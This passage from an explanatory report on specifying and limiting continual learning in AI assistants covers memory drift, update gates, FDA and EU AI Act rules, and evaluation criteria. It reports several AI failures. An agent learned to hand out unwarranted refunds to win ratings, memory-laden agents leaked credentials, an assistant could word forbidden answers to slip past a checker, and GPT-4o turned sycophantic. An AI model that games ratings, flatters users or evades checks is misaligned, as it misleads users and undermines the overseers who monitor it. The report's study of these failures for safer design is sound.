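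They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings, apparently because of that one episode.

A rise in bad behaviour over months doesn't always come from memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, covering the period when the company was heading for collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory, as the mail itself became more sensitive. To separate the two causes, they saved the memory after ℓ interactions and put the same 40 requests to a read-only copy. The model answered each request twice, once with the memory and once without. They counted a violation only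 if the answer with memory was unsafe, the other was safe, and the unsafe content came from the memory. The rate is

q(ℓ) = counted violations / 40

They did this for eight memory designs at a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. In designs that searched the whole history widely, q rose to between 0.3 and 0.5. In a design that used only recent text, q mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling past interactions did not remove the rise, so the memory's contents mattered more than the order in which they arrived.

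These rates overstate everyday risk because the researchers chose requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure also counts only harm, so a request scores zero if memory prevents an unsafe answer.

Adding text to an agent's memory can make the agent less safe even when the text is harmless. In a further test on OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw, each agent had saved a note describing a workflow that would expose passwords or keys. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer conversations to its memory. Across four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the agents exposed more credentials as the memory grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of 20 tasks) and 30%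 on SecLaw (six of 20). With so few tasks, the differences between models are uncertain, but the increase across all seven combinations is stronger evidence. It also makes it more likely that memory length contributed to the coding agent's drop in refusals.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two effects. It measures how much an agent's use of tools deteriorates with biased memories and subtracts the deterioration with neutral ones:

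Δ = r_biased − r_neutral

Biased memories did extra damage in every model tested, and a small share of them was enough to cause nearly all of it. Deleting most of the biased memories may therefore improve behaviour very little.

Finding the responsible note also takes a lot of computation. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that a suspicious note may be irrelevant, and that the way to tell is to rerun the task with that note neutralized and everything else unchanged. If the assistant retrieved 20 notes, testing each one takes 20 extra runs for one answer. Even then, if two notes give the same bad advice, removing either one alone may change nothing. This is too slow for live use, but the staff can do it after an incident if the system logged which notes it retrieved.

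Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tried a monitor that needs less computation and checks the request and the retrieved text before the model answers. It caught 97% of the violations at the medical practice and 98% at the registrar. The reported scores, which combine accuracy and coverage, imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. An assistant that ignored its memory after every alarm would therefore lose the benefit of many harmless notes.

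The size of that benefit is unclear from these experiments. Al-Tawaha and colleagues state that wider retrieval and more summarizing make an assistant more useful, but they measure only the risks. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested relies on distilled strategies and performs well on a standard software-repair benchmark, which is indirect evidence that memory helps. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports, from its author's own experience, that newer models use their notes better. It also proposes a training method that would work as a test. A model finishes a task and writes notes, and a fresh copy then uses them on the same task, on similar tasks and on very different ones. Results on the very different tasks would reveal notes that help with one job but hinder others.

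The help desk could run this kind of test on 200 new tickets, answering each with and without the notes. Suppose 18 tickets are solved only with the notes and 8 only without them. The net gain is ten tickets, but if the notes made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. The staff also have to judge the answers rather than rely on ratings, because a memory that leads an agent to hand out refunds will improve its ratings.

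### Records that come back after deletion

The typical error in the memory field is to give a retention period for the source but not for its copies. "We delete tickets after 90 days" can be true even if the same information stays in the notes for years.

The staff can look for this by planting 20 tickets that contain invented facts, such as the number of a room that doesn't exist. After the assistant has written its notes and Sunday's training has run, they delete the tickets by the normal procedure. Then they search the notes and ask the assistant about each fact. If its answers include six of the facts, they switch off the notes and ask again. Any facts still in its answers probably come from the adapter.

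If none of the 20 comes back, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That result is also weak evidence that the adapter has forgotten them, since the two-weight model kept a trace of task A after it stopped giving the old answer. A stronger check is to train a second adapter on the same tickets without the planted ones, then teach both adapters the invented facts. If the original consistently learns them faster, it probably still holds a trace of the deleted tickets.

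## Setting limits on change

Developers often cannot remove the effect of a bad record after the model has trained on it, so they need a way to stop harmful updates before release. The limits field can contain four kinds of limit, shown here for the help-desk assistant.

| Limit | Example | How to check it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that may not change | The main model's weights | Compare the files before and after an update | A fixed part can have a new effect when the parts around it change |
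| Behaviour that may not change | Never reveal another student's grades | Put the same test requests to every version | Untested requests, and behaviour that is close to failing |
| Maximum distance from a tested version | The adapter stays close to September's version | Calculate the distance | A serious change can cover a short distance |
| Conditions for accepting, pausing or reversing an update | Keep the old adapter if the new one scores over a point lower | Test before release and monitor afterwards | Slow decline, and harm done before anyone reacts |

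A ban on changing certain parts is the easiest of these to verify, because software can compare two files exactly. But the system's behavior can still change. If the spam filter's threshold stays at 0.8 while retraining lowers the score of typical spam from 0.9 to 0.75, that spam now reaches the inbox.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring developers to separate "stable" components, which carry the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones that learn. Freezing the main model and training an adapter does not fully achieve this, because the adapter adds its output to the main model's and can override a refusal. A separate frozen program that checks every answer comes closer, since updates to the assistant cannot alter it. The assistant could still learn to phrase forbidden answers in ways that the checker misses, especially if blocked answers lower its reward. The Initiative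 says that none of its proposals is fully developed.

### Small steps and large changes

A toy model shows why the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. Suppose an assistant refuses a request when this score is above zero:

score = a · max(0, bx) − c

Requests for malware have x = 1 and ordinary requests have x = 0. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.99, malware requests score 0.01 and the assistant refuses them all. An update that raises c to 1.01 moves one weight by only 0.02, but the assistant now agrees to all malware requests. Suppose another update instead changes a to 0.01 and b to 100. The weights move a distance of about 99, but no request's score changes. Limiting the distance the weights can move to 1 would therefore allow the harmful update and block the harmless one.

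Developers can instead measure how far the answers have moved. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the old probability p₀ of each answer y to a request x with the new probability p:

D = average over x of Σ p₀(y | x) · ln[p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)]

This measure excludes changes in the weights that don't affect the answers, but averaging can hide a rare and serious change. Suppose an assistant used to open with "Hello" 90% of the time and "Hi" otherwise, and an update makes the two equally common, which gives D = 0.37. Another update raises the chance that the assistant complies with a request for malware from 1% to 99%, but affects only one request in 10,000. This gives D = 0.00045, about 1/800 as large.

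The Oxford proposal for "drift bounds" would keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it drifts too far. This is a sensible use of distance, as long as nobody treats a short distance as a reason to skip the tests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that two nearly identical systems could also diverge exponentially as they continue learning, although how often this happens is an open empirical question. One design they suggest is a contractive update rule, which brings two versions closer together when both receive the same experience. If each update reduces the distance between them by 10%, the effect of one corrupted batch falls to about 12% of its original size after 20 more updates. But the effect of a useful batch fades just as fast unless later data reinforce it.

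Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that they can miss a gradual decline until the behaviour is gone. In the toy model, suppose c starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 with every update. Malware requests at first score 0.8, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the assistant refuses them all. The next update brings the score to zero, and the assistant refuses none. A test that records only whether the assistant refused would show no change before that update, but recording the score would reveal the decline.

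The Oxford Initiative hopes that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, will eventually do this for real models. It gives the example of checking, after every batch of updates, the 50 features that produce refusals. Such tools don't exist yet, but developers can already record the probability of a refusal instead of a pass or fail.

### Ashby's essential variables

Choosing limits also means deciding which changes matter. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) compares a man whose hair is cut from four inches to one inch with a man whose systolic blood pressure drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30. Both quantities fall by 75%, but only the drop in blood pressure is quickly fatal. Ashby calls quantities like blood pressure essential variables. An animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within certain limits, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them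 within those limits. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%.

His method for finding the essential variables is to disturb each one and watch what follows. The system soon recovers from a large change in an unimportant variable, while a large change in an essential variable spreads to the others. At the help desk, a new greeting would probably have no further effects, but a rise in wrong answers might drive students away, leaving fewer people to correct the assistant and leading to more wrong answers.

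Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to show how a system can reorganize itself when an essential variable goes out of bounds. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled a current to the other three. Some settings of the connections brought the magnets back to the centre after a push, while others drove them further away. Whenever a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a switch in its unit changed the connections to new random values. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which made 390,625 combinations. The switches kept changing the connections until the magnets stayed near the centre.

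Ashby calls such a system ultrastable. If an ordinary automatic pilot were connected to the ailerons in reverse, it would make every roll worse. An ultrastable one would change its own connections until it levelled the plane. Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as a regulator that handles one type of disturbance and can reorganize itself when it meets another. In this example, turbulence would be the first type and the reversed connection the second.

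The homeostat stops changing at the first setting that works, even if another would hold the magnets steadier. An update rule that maximizes a reward keeps changing the system as long as the reward can rise. Suppose one version of the help-desk assistant satisfies 80% of students and reveals personal data in 0.1% of answers, while a second satisfies 90% and reveals personal data in 2%. If the reward is the satisfaction rate minus five times the leak rate, the second version scores 80 and the first scores 79.5. A limit of 0.5% on the leak rate rules out the second version, no matter how many students it satisfies.

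Reorganization has to start before the variable reaches a fatal value, so Ashby places the trigger closer to normal than that value. Suppose the help desk can tolerate 10% wrong answers, the rate can rise by one percentage point an hour, and the staff need two hours to notice a problem and one to restore an old version. The trigger then has to be 7%, because the rate could rise three points before the old version is restored.

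Random search would be a bad way to repair a deployed assistant, because some of the settings tried could be disastrous. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal and another of Ashby's examples, is a better model. When irritating particles reach it, it usually bends aside at first. If that fails, it briefly reverses the water current, then contracts into its tube, where it can't feed, and finally abandons the tube and swims away. The staff could likewise reject one update, then pause all learning, then restore an earlier version, and finally switch the assistant off. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing systems with "circuit-breakers" that pause or roll back learning. The specification should define what triggers each step and who can override it.

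Ashby also shows that fixing one variable in a stable system can make the rest unstable. When he joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a glass fibre, the machine became unstable and then found new settings that worked. Removing the fibre made the machine unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre. Removing a limit therefore needs as much testing as adding one. Suppose a program cuts every help-desk answer off at 100 words. Nobody complains about length, and the assistant gradually learns to write longer answers. If the staff then remove the program, students will suddenly receive 800-word replies.

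### Thirty small losses

An acceptance gate is a test that an update must pass before it goes into service. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of test cases correctly, and its gate rejects any update that scores more than one percentage point below the version it would replace. If each of the next thirty updates loses 0.5 points, they all pass, and the assistant's score falls to 75%.

| Update | Score | Fall from previous version | Fall from original | Gate against previous version | Gate against original |
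|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 89.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 88.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | Accept | Reject |
| 30 | 75.0% | 0.5 | 15.0 | Accept | Reject |

A gate that compares each update with the original stops the decline at the third update. The assistant then stays at 89% until an update scores at least that high. A test for "no significant regressions", like the one Cursor runs on each Composer checkpoint, should therefore specify the version it compares against.

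Comparing only with the original can miss a sudden drop. If good updates have raised the score to 96%, the gate would still allow a fall to 89%. It is safer to use both comparisons and reject an update that fails either.

So far the scores describe 1,000 particular cases, but the staff care about all the questions students might ask. If both versions answer the same n cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

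SE ≈ √(b + c) / n

where b is the number of cases that only the old version gets right and c the number that only the new one gets right. Suppose each small update breaks 20 cases and repairs 15. The standard error is 0.6 points, so with fresh test cases every time the gate against the previous version would reject a little under one in five of these updates. That only slows the decline, which would take about 36 attempts instead of 30.

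The gate against the original can also give the wrong result. As later versions diverge from the original, they disagree with it on more cases. If they disagree on 100 of the 1,000, the standard error is one point, and a version that is truly two points worse has about a one in six chance of passing. If the staff test a similar version on fresh cases every night for a week, the chance that at least one passes is over 70%. Reusing the same cases doesn't solve this, because repeated attempts then favour versions that happen to do well on those cases.

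A stricter gate accepts an update only if the staff can be 95% confident that the true fall is less than one point. If d is the measured fall in percentage points, the condition is

d + 1.645 × SE ≤ 1

A thousand test cases are too few to enforce a one-point limit reliably. With a standard error of one point, a new version would have to score 0.65 points better than the original to pass. To give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing, the staff would need about 6,200 cases, assuming the two versions still disagree on a tenth of them.

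An average score can also hide the most important failures. If ten of the 1,000 cases are requests for another student's grades, an update could fail all ten and lower the average by only one percentage point. Requests like these need their own test that allows no failures. Even with no failures, it takes about 300 requests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

### The FDA's change control plan

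Two official schemes let developers declare in advance how a product will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for medical devices that use AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) explains that without this scheme, manufacturers may have to apply separately for permission to make each change. If the FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

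The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends a plan in three parts. For software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, an invented plan might contain:

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance expected of them | Retrain every three months to read images from new scanners |
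| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | Use 7,000 test images from other hospitals, and reject any version that may detect over one point fewer cases than the original |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Results on old scanners could get worse, so test those separately |

The December 2024 version of the guidance has the same three parts. It covers changes that need human review and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The FDA expects manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance and to keep test data separate from training data. A plan should also explain how users will learn about updates.

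The guidance is nonbinding, but an authorized plan has legal force. Releasing a version that failed the plan's performance criteria would deviate from the plan. A deviation generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, which prohibits selling such a device across state lines. A manufacturer will probably need a new application to make a significant change outside the plan.

The FDA also has a rule that resembles a gate against the original. Many manufacturers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it authorized before any changes were made under the plan. A modified version can become the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. The rule covers comparisons between products, not each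 update to a product, but developers could do the same with their gates and move the baseline only after a full review.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the definition also covers frozen systems. The main rules on continued learning apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess students' work. An ordinary help desk system is probably not high-risk.

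A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and needs another after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the change must have been part of that assessment. It gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment.

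Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any that remain. If the X-ray software misses a type of pneumonia and doctors rely on its reports, the patients' records may label those images "healthy". Retraining on the records would reinforce the error. The provider could reduce the risk by having doctors label a random sample of images without seeing the software's answer.

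The exception for predetermined changes doesn't specify how precise the declaration has to be. "The weights will change in response to user feedback" describes a change in advance but gives an assessor almost nothing to evaluate. A declaration that specifies the adapter, the data, the weekly schedule and the lowest acceptable score is much more useful. Practitioners also complain that the definition of "substantial modification" is vague, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*.

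The Act's obligations for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes.

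Neither scheme covers all seven fields of a specification. The comparison below includes the Act's rules on feedback loops and its Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain.

| Field | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Yes: intended patients and settings | Partly: the intended purpose |
| Inputs | Partly: data for retraining and testing | Partly: training data and feedback loops |
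| Structures | Yes: the parts that planned modifications affect | Yes: the predetermined changes |
| Update rule | Yes: how to develop and release each modification | Partly: training methods and ways to keep the system compliant |
| Memory | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Limits | Yes: the planned modifications and acceptance criteria | Yes: the predetermined changes |
| Success criterion | Partly: performance criteria for each modification | Partly: what the system optimizes and how the provider measures performance |

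Without a memory entry, a provider could describe every planned change to the weights and still leave out the notes the system writes to its store. Neither scheme requires a standard for comparing ways of learning, so the X-ray manufacturer doesn't have to show that retraining every three months is better than retraining once a year.

Both schemes also assume that one organization controls the changes. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool gradually causes it to discriminate against clients. The original developer had prevented discrimination, and another company had adapted the model for insurers, so it is unclear which of the three should be liable. A specification can reduce this uncertainty by naming who may approve, pause and reverse updates, although a court might still assign liability differently.

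### How tight should the limits be?

The case for tight limits is that mistakes are easier to prevent than to repair. Even if the staff restore an old checkpoint, they can't take back personal data that the assistant has already revealed. Tight limits also keep the system closer to the version that people tested, so the test results stay informative for longer.

The objection to limits tight enough to prevent every harmful change is that they would also prevent much of the learning that makes these systems useful. The Oxford Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that knows nothing about software libraries released in March. If it is frozen, it can't learn a team's conventions and may repeat a mistake that users have corrected a hundred times. Wilf-Townsend asks whether it will be possible to permit some kinds of learning while preventing others, and expects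 restrictions on learning to lead to another dispute over the costs and benefits of regulation.

Following Ashby's distinction, developers should set tight limits on a few essential variables, such as leaks of personal data, and looser ones on greetings, answer length and knowledge of new software. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the same weights affect all of these and an update that improves one may damage another. But developers would then reject an update because of the damage it does, not just because it changes a lot.

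A gate can also block learning because its test is out of date. Suppose 30 of the help desk's 1,000 test cases concern a login system that the university has just replaced. The original assistant matches all 30 expected answers and scores 900 in total. An update that learns the new system and changes nothing else matches none of the 30, scores 870 and fails. The staff should correct the 30 expected answers and score both versions again. The original then scores 870 and the update 900, so the update passes.

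Anyone who can change the test's expected answers can loosen the limits and let a bad update through. The test cases therefore belong on the list of parts that no update may change, with a named person who approves each edit.

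## Choosing the criterion of success

The limits on an update still leave many ways of learning open, and the success criterion ranks them. People easily confuse it with the reward, since both are numbers that ought to go up. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart in their mathematics. A reward function gives a number for each action and the observation that follows it. A separate function v(λ, e) measures the performance of a whole agent λ, including how it learns, in environment e. The designer looks for the best agents Λ* in the available set Λ:

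Λ* = arg max v(λ, e), over all λ in Λ

The definition leaves v open, and the choice of v matters even when everyone agrees on the rewards. Suppose one agent earns 10 on its first day and 1 on every later day, while another earns nothing on its first day and 2 on every later day. The second agent scores higher if v is the long-run average reward. If v is instead a sum of rewards in which each day counts half as much as the day before, the first agent scores higher, 11 to 2.

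In this framework v is still a statistic of the rewards, because Abel and colleagues assume that the reward function captures every relevant goal. A specification can't assume that. The spam filter's reward didn't count missed spam, so no way of adding up that reward would have accounted for it. The criterion therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the reward.

### Cumulative payoff and the worst case

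Holland compares adaptive plans by cumulative payoff. If plan s produces the structures A₁, A₂ and so on in environment e, its total after T steps is

U_T(s, e) = U(A₁, e) + U(A₂, e) + … + U(A_T, e)

The total includes every poor structure the plan tries. Holland illustrates the dilemma with a gambler who has two slot machines and doesn't know which pays better. Any coin the gambler spends to find out may go into the worse machine.

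Suppose one way of retraining the spam filter loses 400 points a day during nine days of experiments, then 100 points a day afterward. Another loses 130 points a day from the start. The experiments break even only on day 90, when both methods have lost 11,700 points.

A plan has a different total in each environment, so the criterion also has to combine environments. Judging by the worst case means choosing the plan with the highest value of

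min U_T(s, e), over all e in the environment family

Judging by the worst case removes the need to estimate how likely each environment is. The earlier choice between nightly and weekly retraining depended on how often legitimate senders changed their layouts. In the worst case, nightly retraining is better regardless of that frequency, because it never loses more than 170 points a day, while weekly retraining can lose 260.

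A single environment in which every plan does badly can distort this criterion. Suppose the provider adds an environment with a flood of new spam, where the system loses 700 points a day with nightly retraining and 690 with weekly. Weekly retraining now has the better worst case by ten points, although it is still 90 points worse when layouts change. Comparing each plan with the best available plan in the same environment helps. Nightly retraining is then never more than 30 points behind, while weekly retraining can be 90 behind, so nightly is again the better choice. Under either criterion, whoever writes the environment field strongly influences the result.

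### Two learners and five measures

The measures below are common in continual learning research. Here r_t is the reward on case t, r_t(π) is the reward a fixed policy π would have received on that case, and a_i is accuracy on skill i.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | (1/T) Σ r_t | Reward per case over the whole period |
| Static regret | max_π Σ r_t(π) − Σ r_t | How much more the best single fixed policy would have earned |
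| Dynamic regret | Σ max_π r_t(π) − Σ r_t | How much more the system would have earned with the best policy for each case |
| Retention | a_i(now) − a_i(when practice on i stopped) | How much of an earlier skill is left |
| Recovery time | Smallest k such that accuracy stays at or above a threshold from k cases after a change | How long a change disrupts the system |

An invented stream of 1,000 cases shows how these criteria can disagree: 500 cases of type A, then 300 of type B, then 200 of type A again. A fast learner gets 50% right in the first 20 cases of each block and 95% after that. A steady learner always gets 90% of type A and 70% of type B right. Over the whole stream, the fast learner gets 466 + 276 + 181 = 923 cases right, and the steady learner gets 450 + 210 + 180 = 840.

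But suppose someone tests copies of both learners on type A after case 800, just before A returns. The fast learner scores 50% and the steady one 90%, so the ranking reverses.

To calculate the regrets, suppose the fixed policies are two specialists, each 95% accurate on its own type and 50% accurate on the other. The A specialist does better over the whole stream, with 815 correct. Switching between the specialists at exactly the right moments would give 950 correct.

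| Measure | Fast learner | Steady learner | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.923 | 0.840 | Fast |
| Static regret | −108 | −25 | Fast |
| Dynamic regret | 27 | 110 | Fast |
| Retention of A after case 800 | −45 points | 0 | Steady |
| Cases needed to reach 90% on B | 20 | Never reaches it | Fast |
| Cases needed to reach 90% when A returns | 20 | 0 | Steady |

The total already counts the mistakes caused by forgetting. When A returns, the fast learner gets 10 of the first 20 cases right and the steady learner gets 18, but the fast learner more than makes up the difference later. Retention deserves separate weight if the future may differ from the test stream. If A and B alternated in equal blocks of fewer than 60 cases, the steady learner would have the higher total. It would also do better on the original stream if a mistake in the 20 cases after a switch were more than about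 eight times as harmful as any other mistake. That could be true if each switch came with an emergency, such as a wave of hacked accounts.

The 50% score doesn't show what went wrong. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes losing an ability from failing to recognize when to use it. The tester could tell a copy of the fast learner that the cases are type A and switch off its updates. If the copy then scores 95%, the skill survived and the learner had only failed to notice the switch. The paper also warns against testing only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks can drop sharply when training on a new one begins and then partly recover, so a test at the end would miss the lowest point.

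Static regret is popular with theorists because they can often prove that it grows slowly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) proves this for an agent that learns a model of its world as it goes. Under the paper's assumptions, the model's total extra loss over one fixed set of weights grows no faster than the logarithm of time, so the average extra loss per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is strong if one model is right throughout, but if conditions change, the best fixed policy may be mediocre in all of them, and beating it proves little. For example, both learners above have negative static regret, even though one of them gets 30% of B wrong.

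Dynamic regret sets a higher standard, which a continual learner may never meet. The fast learner loses nine correct answers at each switch, so if switches keep coming at the same rate, its regret per case never falls to zero. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find that limited computation also typically makes regret persist, because it restricts the information an agent can use, and that it can make continued adaptation useful even in an environment that doesn't change. A specification should therefore state what nonzero regret per case is acceptable.

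### Why not an optimal policy?

Reinforcement learning researchers have often judged an algorithm by whether it converges to an optimal policy. Bowling and Elelimy consider this a poor standard for endless learning. A system that can reach such a policy, as in checkers, doesn't need to keep learning, and a system much smaller than its world can't compute or store one. Evaluators also can't estimate a deployed system's expected total reward by running it repeatedly from the same starting point. Average reward doesn't solve this, because if a system can't return to earlier conditions, its high average may come from a lucky start.

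The comparison in hindsight that they propose instead is called deviation regret. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the system's policy, such as "always use September's checkpoint". The measure asks how much better the system would have done with that change, starting from each situation it actually reached:

ρ_T(φ) = (1/T) Σ ( E[G_t with φ | h_{t−1}] − E[G_t without φ | h_{t−1}] )

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + … + γ^{H−1}R_{t+H−1}

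Here h_{t−1} is the history so far, H is the number of future steps compared, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A system that adapts well should bring ρ_T near or below zero for every deviation in a chosen set.

Their example has two states. Staying in the good state gives a reward of 2 per step, staying in the poor state gives 1, and switching gives −10. With γ = ½, an agent that reached the poor state by exploring can stay there for a return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, or switch back for −10 + ½ × 4 = −8. Staying is better, so the agent has no positive deviation regret. Comparing it with an agent that had never left the good state, whose return is 4, would penalize it forever for one old mistake. If γ is above 11/12, the later rewards outweigh the −10 for switching, and an agent that stays has positive deviation regret. Whether staying counts as good adaptation therefore depends on the discount.

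Bowling and Elelimy tried the measure on PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Ten agents learned to control a simulated swimmer for 50 million steps without resets. All ten improved at first but had failed by about 20 million steps. The deviations were each agent's own earlier checkpoints, and the best of these almost always earned more when started from the situations in which the agent was failing. So a policy that the same network could represent would have done better there, whereas a falling average reward could also mean that the task had become harder. The agents used settings common for versions of such tasks with resets, however, so better tuning might have postponed the collapse.

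Estimating deviation regret on a live system is harder, because nobody sees what reward the alternative policy would have received. The proposed method estimates it by reweighting the logged results. If the help-desk assistant asks a clarifying question 20% of the time and the alternative would ask 60% of the time, each logged question counts three times. Over five such steps the weights multiply to 243, so a few lucky conversations can dominate the estimate. The proof also requires the system to take every action with a fixed minimum probability. A help desk can't reveal grades at random, so the staff would have to exclude forbidden actions from both policies.

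Bowling and Elelimy accept the objection that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. For example, an agent's first move, made without any information, might lead either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock or to endless games of Go against a strong player. An agent that happens to choose the easy game will earn more than an excellent learner that chooses Go. Deviation regret doesn't reward that luck, but it has no common scale for agents in such different situations. A provider can use it to check whether its system is adapting well, but a buyer can't use it to choose between two systems.

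### Ten properties and no single score

Meinert and colleagues list ten properties (they call them desiderata) that a continually learning agent should have:

| | Property | What it asks of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task-free, non-episodic online learning | Keep learning in one uninterrupted run, with no announced tasks and no resets |
| 2 | Sustainable stability and plasticity | Keep useful abilities and stay able to learn, revise and relearn |
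| 3 | Bounded adaptive capacity | Manage storage, model size and computation within stated limits |
| 4 | Adaptive hierarchical computation | Spend little computation on simple problems and more on complex ones |
| 5 | Active sensing | Choose which information to seek, and in how much detail |
| 6 | Persistent memory and long-range credit | Recall old information when it matters, and trace late results to their causes |
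| 7 | Reward-independent learning and transfer | Learn things before any reward depends on them, and use them later |
| 8 | Predictive world modelling and reasoning | Predict what possible actions would lead to |
| 9 | Outcome trade-offs | Weigh delays, competing objectives and rare but severe risks |
| 10 | Concurrent hierarchical planning | Build plans from reusable parts and coordinate several at once |

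Evidence for the other nine properties counts only under the conditions set by the first. The system must get no outside signal of which task it faces or when the task changes. Nobody may reset the world, because a reset can refill used-up resources or rescue the system from its own mistakes. Updates must continue throughout.

These conditions would change the result for the two learners. If a tester announced each switch, the fast learner could save its type A weights and reload them when A returned. It would then seem to forget nothing, but it would still forget in a deployment without announcements. Such help can also be hard to spot. For example, 3RL gives no task labels to the part that chooses actions, but its training program stores data from the current task separately from data from old tasks, so the update rule still depends on knowing when the task changed.

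A single score can't represent all ten properties, since they can fail separately. An agent may remember an event but lose the skill to act on it, or the reverse. A high total reward can also hide a rare disaster if thousands of small gains outweigh it. Good results from ten different experiments don't show that one agent has all ten properties at once, and Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation that does.

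Putting everything into one reward has a deeper problem. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that a reward function requires a preference between any two outcomes. The help desk would have to decide how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one leaked grade. Another requirement rules out some risk-sensitive goals.

Meinert and colleagues call their list of ten properties opinionated and don't treat it as a set of tests that every agent must pass. This is wise, because earlier lists had five or seven entries, and they concede that neither inspecting a system nor testing its behaviour can settle whether it has the fourth property. For a help desk, retention and rare risks matter a great deal, but active sensing hardly matters.

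A provider with two versions still has to choose one to release. A reasonable rule is to report the measures separately, set minimum values for a few, and rank the versions that meet them by a single measure. If neither learner may ever fall below 65% on either type, the fast learner is excluded despite its 923 correct answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is an instructive public case of a reward that diverged from the criterion. OpenAI described it in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and, at more length, in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025). OpenAI trained a new version, tested it and released it to everyone; the deployed model didn't learn from each conversation. The case is still relevant because the new version had learned from users' ratings, which a continually learning assistant might also use.

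OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them).

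Adding a new signal can change which answer ranks first, even if the old one remains. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The ranking flips when approval's weight passes one third.

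Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations gave generally positive results, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

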